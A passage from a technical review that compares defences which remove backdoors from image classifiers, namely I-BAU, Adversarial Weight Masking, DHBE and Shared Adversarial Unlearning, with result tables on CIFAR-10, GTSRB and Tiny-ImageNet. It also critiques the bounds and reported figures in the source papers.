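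The generalisation theorems concern whether a model that resists a perturbation on the clean set will also resist it on new images. For linear models and a shared perturbation, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. The bound for separate perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in one term, where $d$ is the number of input values. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10, which favours a shared perturbation when clean images are scarce.

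Zeng and colleagues claim that their bound for neural networks also improves with more clean images, but the printed formula doesn't support this. Two of its factors each grow like $\sqrt n$, so together they cancel the $n$ in the denominator, and what remains grows slowly with $n$. The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, yet Zeng and colleagues present smaller errors in wider networks as confirmation of it.

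Their measurements support the practical claim better. After I-BAU, the training and test errors on triggered images differed by 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000.

### Seven added triggers

Zeng and colleagues tested eleven attacks, seven of which add a pattern to the image or paste one on. The "L0" trigger is optimised to change few pixels, and the "L2" trigger to have a small Euclidean length. The "Smooth" trigger avoids the high-frequency traces that many triggers leave. The two Trojan triggers, a square and a watermark, come from the TrojanNN method. The attacker poisoned 20% of the data, and the defender had 5,000 clean images, twice as many as in the experiments on adversarial fine-tuning. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent for CIFAR-10.

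| Attack | Before defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.42 / 8.76 | 83.35 / 12.30 |
| Blend | 84.82 / 99.78 | 83.08 / 33.96 | 82.30 / 12.96 |
| L0 | 85.36 / 100.00 | 83.02 / 8.78 | 84.08 / 9.54 |
| L2 | 85.26 / 100.00 | 80.68 / 8.08 | 83.48 / 7.48 |
| Smooth | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.72 / 46.88 | 83.46 / 18.30 |
| Trojan square | 84.76 / 99.66 | 81.30 / 8.02 | 83.18 / 9.82 |
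| Trojan watermark | 84.92 / 99.96 | 81.76 / 6.02 | 83.58 / 3.42 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 86.38 / 85.02 | 85.38 / 82.88 | 80.34 / 10.46 |

Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as chance level, so they apparently include images of the target class in the ASR. If they do, an ASR near 10% is a complete success, and these figures aren't directly comparable with the 1% or 2% in earlier tables. The 3.42% for the watermark would then be suspiciously low, because the repaired model would have to misclassify most triggered images that belong to the target class. That would mean the trigger still affects the model.

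I-BAU's advantage is consistency. Neural Cleanse matches it on several triggers but fails on Blend, Smooth and the all-to-all attack. I-BAU did worst on the Smooth trigger, where fine-pruning reached a lower ASR of 9.44%. The CIFAR-10 comparison also has a flaw that may favour I-BAU. Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's ASR at the point where its accuracy had fallen about as much as the best rival defence's, and a defender couldn't use that rule to decide when to stop.

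On GTSRB, 100 rounds of I-BAU reduced the ASR of each of the seven triggers to 5.11% or less. Accuracy rose slightly in every case, probably because the model had 5,000 new images to learn from.

In the hardest test, one model had seven triggers, each with a different target. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98.37% to 12.96%, but it took more than 200 rounds and accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. On GTSRB, the average ASR fell to 4.18% with no loss of accuracy.

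With one trigger and one target, a single round was usually enough. Zeng and colleagues measured how long each defence took to bring the ASR below 20%. They report an average of 7.35 seconds for I-BAU, and their table lists 6.82 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.84 for GTSRB. They also say I-BAU is more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient rival, but in the same table fine-pruning took 45.33 seconds on CIFAR-10 and Neural Attention Distillation took 79.14 on GTSRB, about 7 and 10 times as long as I-BAU. A defender can't see the ASR, so they would probably run I-BAU for longer to be safe.

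### Triggers that one pattern can't reproduce

No single pattern can reproduce the triggers of the input-aware attack or WaNet, which is why Neural Cleanse struggled with them. The same objection applies to a universal perturbation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula describes only added patterns, and they tested four attacks that don't fit it: WaNet, the input-aware attack, an attack that replaces the whole picture with a Hello Kitty image, and the hidden trigger attack, which poisons the training data with adversarial noise.

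| Attack | Before: ACC / ASR | After I-BAU: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image replaced | 83.82 / 100.00 | 82.12 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 94.36 / 99.62 | 92.86 / 10.80 |
| Input-aware | 87.28 / 99.20 | 86.46 / 9.58 |
| Hidden trigger | 73.41 / 89.00 | 84.06 / 0.23 |

The WaNet and input-aware results are close to chance, so I-BAU worked despite the lack of a common pattern. The other two tests are weaker evidence. In the first, every triggered input is the same picture, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%. In the last, the attack had an ASR of only 18.30% until Zeng and colleagues raised its noise limit from 16 to 50, and the resulting model had poor accuracy even before the defense.

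None of the four tests includes plain fine-tuning, which is a serious gap. Mu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images cut the ASR of the input-aware attack and WaNet to below 13%. I-BAU also trains on clean images, so the universal perturbation may have contributed little to its success against these two attacks. For WaNet, Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and did not limit the size of $\delta$, while their main experiments used a rate of 0.1 and a limit of 10.

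The tests by Niu and colleagues also cast doubt on the objection. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU left a much lower ASR for the input-aware attack than for BadNets or Blend, the reverse of what we would expect if the objection were right. This may be because the model recognises all the input-dependent triggers with some of the same neurons. A universal perturbation would then only have to activate those neurons, which it could do without looking like any of the triggers. I-BAU also computes a new $\delta$ in each round, so several rounds can cover effects that one pattern can't.

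### A hundred clean images

Zeng and colleagues reduced the clean set in a test with the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. The model started with 84.92% accuracy and an attack success rate of 99.96%.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.39 / 6.53 | 80.63 / 10.07 | 82.21 / 6.96 |
| 500 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 80.07 / 5.20 |
| 100 | 84.10 / 99.92 | 69.51 / 1.12 | 76.90 / 4.00 |

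DeepInspect, which trains a generator to reconstruct triggers, also removed the backdoor with 100 clean images, but Zeng and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy fell by more than 10 points. With I-BAU, accuracy fell by 8 points. The main drawback of a small clean set is therefore lower accuracy, at least for this trigger.

Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds Trojan triggers more easily than others, since Trojan triggers are themselves produced by optimisation. The test with 100 images used only one trigger, which was of this easier kind.

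### One image per class with Adversarial Weight Masking

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, keep the universal perturbation but change how the model unlearns it. They argue that fine-tuning on a handful of images damages what the network has learned about ordinary pictures. Their method, AWM, leaves the original weights alone and multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask $m$, which the defender finds by solving

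$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x;m\odot\theta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x+\Delta;m\odot\theta),y\big)+\gamma\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, the second unlearns the worst universal perturbation $\Delta$, and the third favours small mask values. AWM adjusts as many numbers as fine-tuning does, one per weight, but it can only weaken existing connections, so it is less able to memorise ten images.

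AWM alternates between ten steps on $\Delta$ and ten steps on the mask, restarting $\Delta$ from zero each time, and doesn't use a hypergradient. It works well, so simple alternation can't fully explain the erratic results that Zeng and colleagues got. The algorithm they used for the perturbations is probably part of the reason. The printed algorithm for AWM has the signs of both steps reversed.

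The next table shows results for a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 as the clean set shrinks. The model is a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned, and it starts at 87.83 / 97.90. ANP is Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

| Clean images | I-BAU | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.41 / 11.26 | 85.56 / 10.18 | 86.94 / 10.46 |
| 500 | 84.88 / 35.61 | 83.39 / 11.15 | 83.56 / 12.11 |
| 200 | 82.38 / 83.89 | 83.52 / 11.53 | 84.26 / 10.90 |
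| 100 | 78.80 / 97.82 | 81.48 / 11.42 | 83.57 / 11.10 |
| 50 | 73.84 / 98.92 | 81.09 / 11.21 | 80.46 / 11.42 |
| 10 | 60.18 / 97.33 | 60.35 / 32.83 | 76.46 / 8.98 |

Chai and Chen also expect an ASR of about 10% from a clean model, so AWM removes the backdoor at every data size. The model's accuracy holds up well with 100 or more images but drops with fewer. With ten images, one per class, AWM brought the ASR of all five attacks in this comparison to between 8.66% and 10.68%, but accuracy fell by 13 points on average. Chai and Chen call this drop minimal, but it is small only compared with the drops from the other methods.

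I-BAU's failure with 100 images conflicts with the result of Zeng and colleagues. The different trigger explains only part of the conflict, because Chai and Chen also tested the Trojan watermark on the same small network that Zeng and colleagues used. In that test, I-BAU with 100 images left an ASR of 30.25%, compared with 4.00% in the original paper.

AWM also failed to remove the L0 trigger's backdoor from the small network, where the ASR was still 33.74% with 200 clean images and 45.36% with 50. It did much better on traffic signs. With one image for each of the 43 classes, it left a ResNet-18 with accuracy above 93% and an ASR below 8% for each of the five single-target attacks. Accuracy fell more for the all-to-all attack, from 98.59% to 87.33%.

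Chai and Chen built AWM step by step from ANP, which perturbs neurons instead of images. Their ablation shows how much the universal perturbation contributes. The figures below are averages over their six tests with ten clean images.

| Version | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 58.3 | 35.4 |
| With a mask on every weight | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| With a universal perturbation of the image | 76.1 | 12.3 |
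| With the penalty on the mask (full AWM) | 76.0 | 10.3 |

The mask causes most of the fall in ASR, even without any perturbed images. Adding the universal perturbation raises accuracy by almost 9 points but lowers the ASR by only about 1 point. A plausible reason is that the perturbation helps the defender identify more precisely which weights respond to a trigger, so the mask damages fewer of the others. In the toy calculation above, ten images gave a direction with a cosine of 0.69 to the trigger, which may be close enough for this purpose.

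Chai and Chen write that AWM also handles "dynamic" triggers, but their evidence comes from WaNet, an attack that applies the same warp to every image. With ten clean images, AWM reduced WaNet's ASR from 99.22% to 7.49% on one small network, while accuracy fell from 89.85% to 76.35%. They did not test the input-aware attack.

The AWM experiments include a model with three triggers at once, because AWM estimates only one perturbation at a time. With ten images, AWM reduced the three triggers' attack success rates from above 95% to between 10% and 16%. Once the mask has weakened the strongest trigger, the next search presumably finds another.

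Chai and Chen say that AWM needs at least one image per class to work properly, and they leave removing backdoors without data to future work.

### No images at all with DHBE

*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for data-free holistic backdoor erasing, removes backdoors without any real data. The methods above perturb clean images and also use them to preserve accuracy while the model changes. DHBE replaces these images with artificial ones and with the outputs of the backdoored model.

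The backdoored model $T$ stays fixed as a teacher, and the defender trains a copy of it, the student $S$. Two further networks turn random numbers into training material:

1. A sample generator produces artificial images $x$. Training rewards it for images on which the teacher and the student disagree.
2. A trigger generator produces patches $p$ of 5 by 5 pixels, which the method adds at random positions. Training rewards it for patches that change the student's output as much as possible.
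3. The student learns to agree with the teacher on the artificial images and to give the same output with and without a patch.

The student's loss combines the two aims:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|T(x)-S(x)\big\|_1+\lambda\,\big\|S(x)-S(x+p)\big\|_1\Big],\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

The first term transfers the teacher's knowledge to the student, and it would transfer the backdoor too. Without the second term and the patches, the student's ASR averaged about 50% over many triggers and was 98% for some. The second term needs no correct labels because it compares the student only with itself. DHBE makes many patches instead of one fixed perturbation, but the trigger generator doesn't receive the image that a patch will be placed on, so its patches have to work on images in general.

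Yan and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, each with patches of three sizes. On average, DHBE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 87.31% to 1.59%, while accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. They exclude images of the target class from the ASR, so the best possible value is close to zero. Plain fine-tuning with 2,000 clean images gave an accuracy of 90.57% and an ASR of 14.31%. The results on other data sets are for BadNets patches.

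| Data set | Patch | Before defence | DHBE, no images | Fine-tuning, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3×3 | 77.30 / 99.99 | 76.06 / 0.66 | 68.55 / 86.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5×5 | 77.29 / 99.83 | 75.17 / 2.58 | 68.49 / 91.48 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 3×3 | 68.61 / 98.56 | 66.61 / 1.18 | 58.36 / 11.91 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5×5 | 68.51 / 99.15 | 64.29 / 2.60 | 56.37 / 18.10 |
| VGGFace2 | 3×3 | 96.85 / 99.97 | 96.32 / 6.49 | 91.49 / 4.35 |
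| VGGFace2 | 5×5 | 96.75 / 99.97 | 95.84 / 0.01 | 92.19 / 14.74 |

On CIFAR-10, DHBE lost less accuracy with no images than AWM did with ten. The networks and attacks differ, but the result makes sense because a network can learn little from ten photographs about how to classify thousands of others, whereas the teacher can supply outputs for as many artificial images as the defender wants.

The artificial images don't look like the training data, but when the student learned to ignore patches on them, those patches also lost their effect on real photographs. So a defender can compute useful substitutes for the trigger without real images when the trigger is a small patch. A patch replaces or adds to a few pixels regardless of what surrounds them, so it probably carries over from artificial to real images more easily than other triggers would.

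Yan and colleagues also pasted several copies of a trigger onto each test image to see whether the repaired models still responded to it. With nine copies of a BadNets patch, the average ASR rose from 2.24% to 60.50% for the fine-tuned models but only from 0.05% to 1.20% for DHBE.

The method relies on triggers being small. Yan and colleagues measure a trigger's size by adding up its changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A 5 by 5 patch with three colour channels can change an image by at most 75, while they estimate the distance between cats and dogs, the closest pair of classes in CIFAR-10, at about 283. The student can therefore learn to ignore the patch without confusing the two animals. A Blend trigger at 10% strength can reach $0.1\times3072\approx307$, so the same reasoning doesn't show that the student would stay accurate while learning to ignore it. All the attacks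 in their experiments use square patches, and they claim success only for patch backdoors, so their results don't show whether DHBE works against Blend, WaNet or the input-aware attack.

DHBE is also slow, taking about six hours on one graphics card. On CIFAR-10, a defender who has 1,000 clean images and knows the target class can do better with a method that models a distribution of possible triggers. That method reached 94.19 / 0.27 in the same tests.

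### Searches from 2025 and 2026

The shortage of clean data remains a problem for newer methods. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* concludes that reliable purification still depends heavily on having enough clean data. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), which removes backdoors by purifying the features of poisoned inputs, assumes the defender has a limited number of clean samples.

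*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes BI-BAU, which searches for a perturbation that aligns with the backdoor's features and also preserves the main content of the image. I-BAU and AWM limit the perturbation's size but don't require it to preserve the content. AWM's default limit allows a total change of 1,000, almost a third of the 3,072 possible on CIFAR-10 and far more than the Trojan watermark's total of about 115. A perturbation that large can raise the loss by making the frog unrecognisable, and training on the result would teach the model little about the trigger. BI-BAU treats the search as a blind inversion problem, in which the defender infers the most probable perturbation without having observed the trigger. The paper reports near-complete removal, including for backdoors that are hard to separate from the ordinary task.

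*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) describes another way to search without images, developed for adversarial attacks. The search starts from random noise and uses regions of the growing perturbation in place of image content. On ImageNet, the resulting perturbations fooled models more often than some computed from real images. A defender could use this search for the inner problem of I-BAU and use the teacher's outputs to preserve accuracy, as DHBE does. However, Lee and colleagues designed the method to attack ordinary models, and it succeeds on them without any trigger to find. On a backdoored model, it might find the general weaknesses that ordinary models also have and miss the backdoor.

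## Unlearning only the adversarial examples that two models share

A search for adversarial examples can find weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to filter these out by comparing the model under repair with an unchanged copy of the backdoored model. Their method, SAU, unlearns perturbed images that both models put in the same wrong class.

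The argument starts from two error rates. The backdoor risk $R_{bd}$ is the share of images outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. The adversarial risk $R_{adv}$ is the share of the same images for which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error. Let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations. If the trigger's change to every image lies in $S$, the trigger is one of the perturbations an adversarial attack could have chosen, so

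$$R_{bd}\le R_{adv}.$$

Training that brings the adversarial risk to zero would therefore remove the backdoor too. But the bound is loose. With a large $S$, an attack can fool even a benign model on nearly every image, so $R_{adv}$ can be close to 100% while $R_{bd}$ is close to zero. Most of the training then targets errors that the trigger doesn't cause. When Wei and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to a Blend model on Tiny-ImageNet, the backdoor risk fluctuated from epoch to epoch and accuracy dropped significantly.

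### Which errors the trigger can cause

Suppose there are only three classes, "airplane" (the target), "frog" and "deer", and the picture shows a frog. The model under repair is wrong if it outputs "airplane" or "deer", while the backdoored copy may output any of the three. Wei and colleagues sort the six resulting combinations into three types.

| Backdoored copy | Model under repair | Type | Can this be a triggered image that still works? |
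|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | airplane | I (shared) | Yes |
| deer | deer | I (shared) | No |
| frog | airplane | II | No |
| frog | deer | II | No |
| deer | airplane | III | No |
| airplane | deer | III | No |

If the trigger works on the backdoored copy, the copy labels a triggered frog "airplane", and the model under repair gives it the same label if the trigger still works there too. A triggered image that works on both models is therefore always a shared adversarial example.

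The reverse isn't true, because the two models can also agree on "deer". A defender who doesn't know the target class can't separate the two cases, but the filter still removes a lot. With ten classes, there are 90 combinations of predictions in which the model under repair is wrong. The two models agree in only nine of them, one of which is the backdoor.

### The tighter bound

Write $h$ for the model under repair and $h_{bd}$ for the backdoored copy. Let $D$ be the $n$ clean images from outside the target class, and $D_s$ those on which the trigger works in the copy. Wei and colleagues define

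$$R_{sub}=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{x\in D_s}\max_{\epsilon\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h(x+\epsilon)=h_{bd}(x+\epsilon)\ne y\big]+\sum_{x\in D\setminus D_s}\max_{\epsilon\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h(x+\epsilon)\ne y\big]\Big]$$

and prove that

$$R_{bd}\le R_{sub}\le R_{adv}.$$

The first inequality holds because a working trigger on an image in $D_s$ is a shared adversarial example, so the first sum counts it. On the remaining images, the second sum counts every adversarial example, including any working trigger. The second inequality holds because shared adversarial examples are a subset of all adversarial examples.

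The defender can't compute $R_{sub}$ without knowing the trigger and the target class, so Wei and colleagues apply the shared condition to all clean images. Including the images outside $D_s$ can lower the bound by at most the share of images on which the trigger never worked. This maximum reduction is 0.08 percentage points for their Blend model on CIFAR-10, but almost 41 points for a BadNets traffic-sign model whose ASR was only 59.25%.

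At the start of the repair, the new bound is no tighter than the old one, because the model under repair begins as an exact copy of the backdoored model and shares all its adversarial examples. The filter has an effect only once training has made the two models differ.

### The search and the loss

SAU looks for a separate perturbation for each image. With $\theta$ for the weights under repair and $\theta'$ for the backdoored ones, the search is

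$$\max_{\epsilon\in S}\;\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[L\big(f(x+\epsilon;\theta),y\big)+L\big(f(x+\epsilon;\theta'),y\big)\Big]-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x+\epsilon;\theta),\,f(x+\epsilon;\theta')\big).$$

The first part rewards perturbations that fool both models. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' class probabilities differ, so the second part rewards similar predictions. The second part alone would not be enough, because both models also classify the unperturbed image correctly as a frog.

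Wei and colleagues set $\lambda_4=1$ and $\lambda_3=0.01$ and run PGD for five steps. PGD may change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 51 brightness levels. Work on adversarial attacks commonly allows 8 levels.

For the first batch, the two models are identical, so the search amounts to an untargeted attack on the backdoored model, as in adversarial fine-tuning. After that, SAU differs from adversarial fine-tuning because it computes new perturbations for every batch. The copy keeps its full backdoor, so it can still guide the search towards the trigger after the other model's backdoor has begun to weaken.

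For the training step, let $\tilde y$ be the class that the backdoored copy gives to the perturbed image. The loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1 L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y\ne y]\,\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\epsilon;\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda_1=\lambda_2=1.$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second makes the model under repair less likely to output the copy's wrong answer, but it doesn't ask for the right one. Its derivatives with respect to the class scores show the difference:

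$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\tilde y}}=p_{\tilde y},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}=-\,\frac{p_{\tilde y}\,p_j}{1-p_{\tilde y}}\quad (j\ne\tilde y).$$

In the earlier example, the model gives a perturbed frog 90% "airplane", 5% "frog" and 5% everything else. Adversarial fine-tuning pushes "airplane" down with a strength of 0.90 and "frog" up with a strength of 0.95. SAU pushes "airplane" down just as hard, but it pushes "frog" up with a strength of only 0.45 and the other classes up with a combined strength of 0.45. Its loss can therefore be low even if the model classifies the frog as a deer.

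The push also fades as the probability of $\tilde y$ falls, so the unlearning stops by itself, unlike the gradient ascent in PUD.

### Triggers outside the allowed perturbations

The proof requires the trigger to lie in $S$, which is usually false for BadNets, although Wei and colleagues call the assumption "quite mild". A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background changes 27 values by 1 each. Each change is five times SAU's limit, and together they have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$.

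Blend's trigger, by contrast, always lies in $S$, because the blended images in these experiments contain 20% of the second picture, so no value can change by more than 0.2. Yet on CIFAR-10, SAU left a higher ASR for Blend (6.14%) than for BadNets (1.53%). With the limit halved to 0.1, the ASR was 6.06% for Blend and 0.80% for BadNets. If the assumption decided the outcome, SAU should have done better against Blend than against BadNets, and the lower limit should have made it less effective against both.

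Wei and colleagues also tried a limit of 300 on the sum of all changes. The patch's changes sum to 27, well within the limit, yet the ASR for BadNets was 1.29%, about the same as before. This is probably because five steps explore very few of the perturbations that such a large limit allows. The search in the printed algorithm also changes every pixel value by the same amount in each step, so it spreads the perturbation over the whole picture and is unlikely to produce a bright patch in one corner.

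The bound therefore doesn't explain the result on BadNets. A better explanation, which also applied to adversarial fine-tuning, is that training on a perturbation that contains only part of the trigger still weakens the trigger's effect, as long as no poisoned images strengthen it again. In the linear model, a perturbation limited to 0.2 can reproduce a fifth of the effect of a black-to-white patch, about six times as much as one limited to 8/255.

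Wei and colleagues do attribute one failure to the assumption. SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.172, but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where it averaged 0.348. But a BadNets patch can exceed both values, and SAU reduced its ASR on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.53%, so the size of the largest change can't fully explain the failure. Wei and colleagues varied the limit only on CIFAR-10, so we don't know whether SAU would have removed WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet with a larger one.

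### Results with 5% clean data

The main experiments use BackdoorBench's attacks and settings. The first table is for CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, 2,500 clean images and a PreAct-ResNet18, a common residual network. LF is a trigger without high-frequency traces, similar to the Smooth trigger used to test I-BAU. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | Before defence | SAU | I-BAU | Neural Cleanse | ANP |
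|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.31 / 1.53 | 89.15 / 1.21 | 89.05 / 1.27 | 90.88 / 4.88 |
| Blend | 93.47 / 99.92 | 90.96 / 6.14 | 88.66 / 13.99 | no effect | 92.97 / 84.88 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 91.59 / 1.27 | 90.29 / 63.36 | 92.61 / 0.76 | 91.04 / 1.32 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 90.32 / 4.18 | 89.09 / 21.83 | 91.62 / 1.41 | 92.64 / 39.99 |
| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 88.56 / 1.67 | 85.85 / 1.28 | no effect | 83.36 / 36.42 |

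SAU also reduced the ASR of SSBA to 1.79% and of WaNet to 1.02%. It is rarely the best against any particular attack, but it is the only method in the table without a serious failure.

Its average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points over all seven attacks, but by 1.4 points when SIG is excluded. At 10% poisoning, every airplane in the SIG model's training data had SIG's stripes. That model's accuracy was about nine points lower than with 5% poisoning, roughly what a model would lose by misclassifying almost all airplanes without stripes. Any training on clean images recovers some of that accuracy, which makes the seven-attack average too favourable.

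Neural Cleanse removed the input-aware backdoor here but left Blend and SIG untouched, the reverse of what Mu and colleagues found. With 5% poisoning, it had no effect on the input-aware attack either. Neural Cleanse returns the model unchanged if its outlier test finds no backdoor, so a small shift in the test's result can determine whether it removes the backdoor or has no effect at all.

On CIFAR-10, SAU also reduced the ASR of the all-to-all versions of BadNets, Blend, input-aware, LF and SIG to between 1.02% and 2.17%. With half the training data poisoned, the ASR after SAU was 2.31% for BadNets and 4.63% for Blend.

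The difference between SAU and I-BAU is much clearer on Tiny-ImageNet. VGG19 is an older network without residual connections. The defender again has 5% of the training data.

| Network and poisoning | Attack | Before defence | SAU | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | BadNets | 56.23 / 100.00 | 51.52 / 0.53 | 52.67 / 98.31 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | Blend | 56.03 / 99.71 | 50.30 / 0.06 | 52.73 / 92.96 |
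| PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | Input-aware | 57.45 / 98.85 | 54.11 / 0.33 | 50.63 / 56.12 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | LF | 55.97 / 98.57 | 52.65 / 0.97 | 52.77 / 88.04 |
| VGG19, 5% | BadNets | 45.40 / 99.98 | 39.95 / 0.00 | 41.78 / 99.90 |
| VGG19, 5% | Blend | 44.97 / 98.64 | 39.47 / 0.01 | 42.17 / 95.89 |
| VGG19, 5% | Input-aware | 48.55 / 98.67 | 41.75 / 0.06 | 44.87 / 84.46 |
| VGG19, 5% | LF | 44.04 / 91.12 | 39.88 / 28.83 | 39.54 / 85.21 |

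SAU also fails in some cases, mostly at the lower poisoning rate. With 5% poisoning, LF's attack success rate was still 44.27% after SAU on Tiny-ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, and SIG's was still 73.47% on CIFAR-10 with VGG19. In the same setting, SAU removed the 10% version of SIG almost completely (0.11%). The lack of training airplanes without the trigger may have made that version easier to remove.

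### Low ASR, but still the wrong class

For BadNets on VGG19, the ASR was 0.00%, but the repaired model classified only 6.27% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 39.95% of ordinary images. The trigger no longer produces the attacker's class, though it still makes the model misclassify most of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

The contrast is sharper on traffic signs. After SAU, a VGG19 with the input-aware backdoor recognised 96.48% of ordinary signs and had an ASR of 0.01%, but it recognised only 11.34% of the signs with a trigger. After I-BAU, the same model had a higher ASR, 10.06%, but recognised 72.08% of the triggered signs. The model repaired by SAU might therefore still be more useful to an attacker who mainly wants a car to misread a stop sign.

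SAU's loss makes this outcome possible because it rewards the model for avoiding one wrong class, whichever class the model predicts instead. It doesn't always happen. For the PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an average of 79.69% of triggered images returned to their true class after SAU, which Wei and colleagues report as the best result among the methods they compared.

### Which part of SAU removes the backdoor

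SAU changes both parts of adversarial training, the search for perturbations and the loss used to unlearn them. Wei and colleagues replaced each part with its ordinary version, a search that attacks only the model being repaired and a loss that trains it to predict the correct label. The figures are for Tiny-ImageNet with a PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, after 20 epochs.

| Search | Loss | BadNets | Blend | LF |
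|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 0.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The shared search removes the backdoor with either loss, but accuracy stays about 13 to 15 points higher with the shared loss, probably because a change of 51 brightness levels can make a picture hard to recognise. Training the model not to label such a picture an airplane does less damage than training it to label the picture a frog.

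Combining the ordinary search with the shared loss gave the worst attack success rate (ASR). Many of the examples found this way go unused, because the loss excludes every perturbed image that the backdoored copy still classifies correctly.

This ablation supports using the backdoored copy, but it doesn't show that the two models have to agree. The shared search attacks the copy and rewards agreement, while the ordinary search does neither. A search that attacked only the copy would separate the effects of these two changes. Adversarial fine-tuning attacks only the copy, but it uses other settings and doesn't compute new perturbations for each batch. Wei and colleagues also did not include it in their comparison.

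### Shrinking the clean set

Wei and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with fewer clean images.

| Clean images | BadNets | Blend | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90.24 / 1.30 | 91.09 / 3.83 | 87.19 / 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 89.24 / 1.31 | 88.82 / 2.53 | 88.00 / 6.79 |
| 500 | 83.04 / 2.17 | 87.71 / 5.41 | 88.69 / 2.84 |
| 50 | 67.86 / 1.41 | 73.95 / 11.62 | 66.69 / 0.30 |
| 10 | 51.43 / 14.38 | 43.54 / 0.00 | 54.95 / 12.62 |

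SAU works down to about 500 images. With fewer, ASR stays fairly low but the model becomes too inaccurate to use. The 0.00% ASR for Blend with ten images is misleading on its own. That model's accuracy is 43.54%, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would put about 6% of these images in the target class by mistake. It has probably almost stopped predicting that class.

With ten images, AWM kept a BadNets model at 76.46% accuracy, probably because it overfits less easily than SAU, which can change the weights freely. In principle, one could train AWM's mask on shared adversarial examples instead of a universal perturbation.

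### Why papers disagree about I-BAU

On Tiny-ImageNet, I-BAU left the BadNets backdoor almost intact. Zeng and colleagues got good results with I-BAU, but they tested on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so part of the difference may come from the data set. However, the results also conflict on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after I-BAU in five sets of experiments. The last column comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which proposed BI-BAU.

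| Attack | Zeng and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | Wei and colleagues, VGG19 | BI-BAU paper, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12.30 | 9.08 | 1.21 | 25.72 | 1.50 |
| Blend | 12.96 | 16.59 | 13.99 | 59.86 | 46.40 |
| SIG | not tested | 4.45 | 1.28 | 90.89 | 93.62 |
| Input-aware | 9.58 | 2.04 | 63.36 | 26.22 | 4.30 |

Some of the differences are only apparent. Zeng and colleagues' values near 10% probably mean complete removal, because of how they calculate the ASR. They also gave I-BAU twice as many clean images as the other groups did, and their stopping rule may have favoured it.

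Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in their main experiments, whereas the BackdoorBench version that Wei and colleagues ran uses 0.0001. Neither value is wrong in itself, because the right rate depends on the optimiser and the network, but a default tuned for one model may have little effect on another. Wei and colleagues chose the size limit and the loss weights for their own method.

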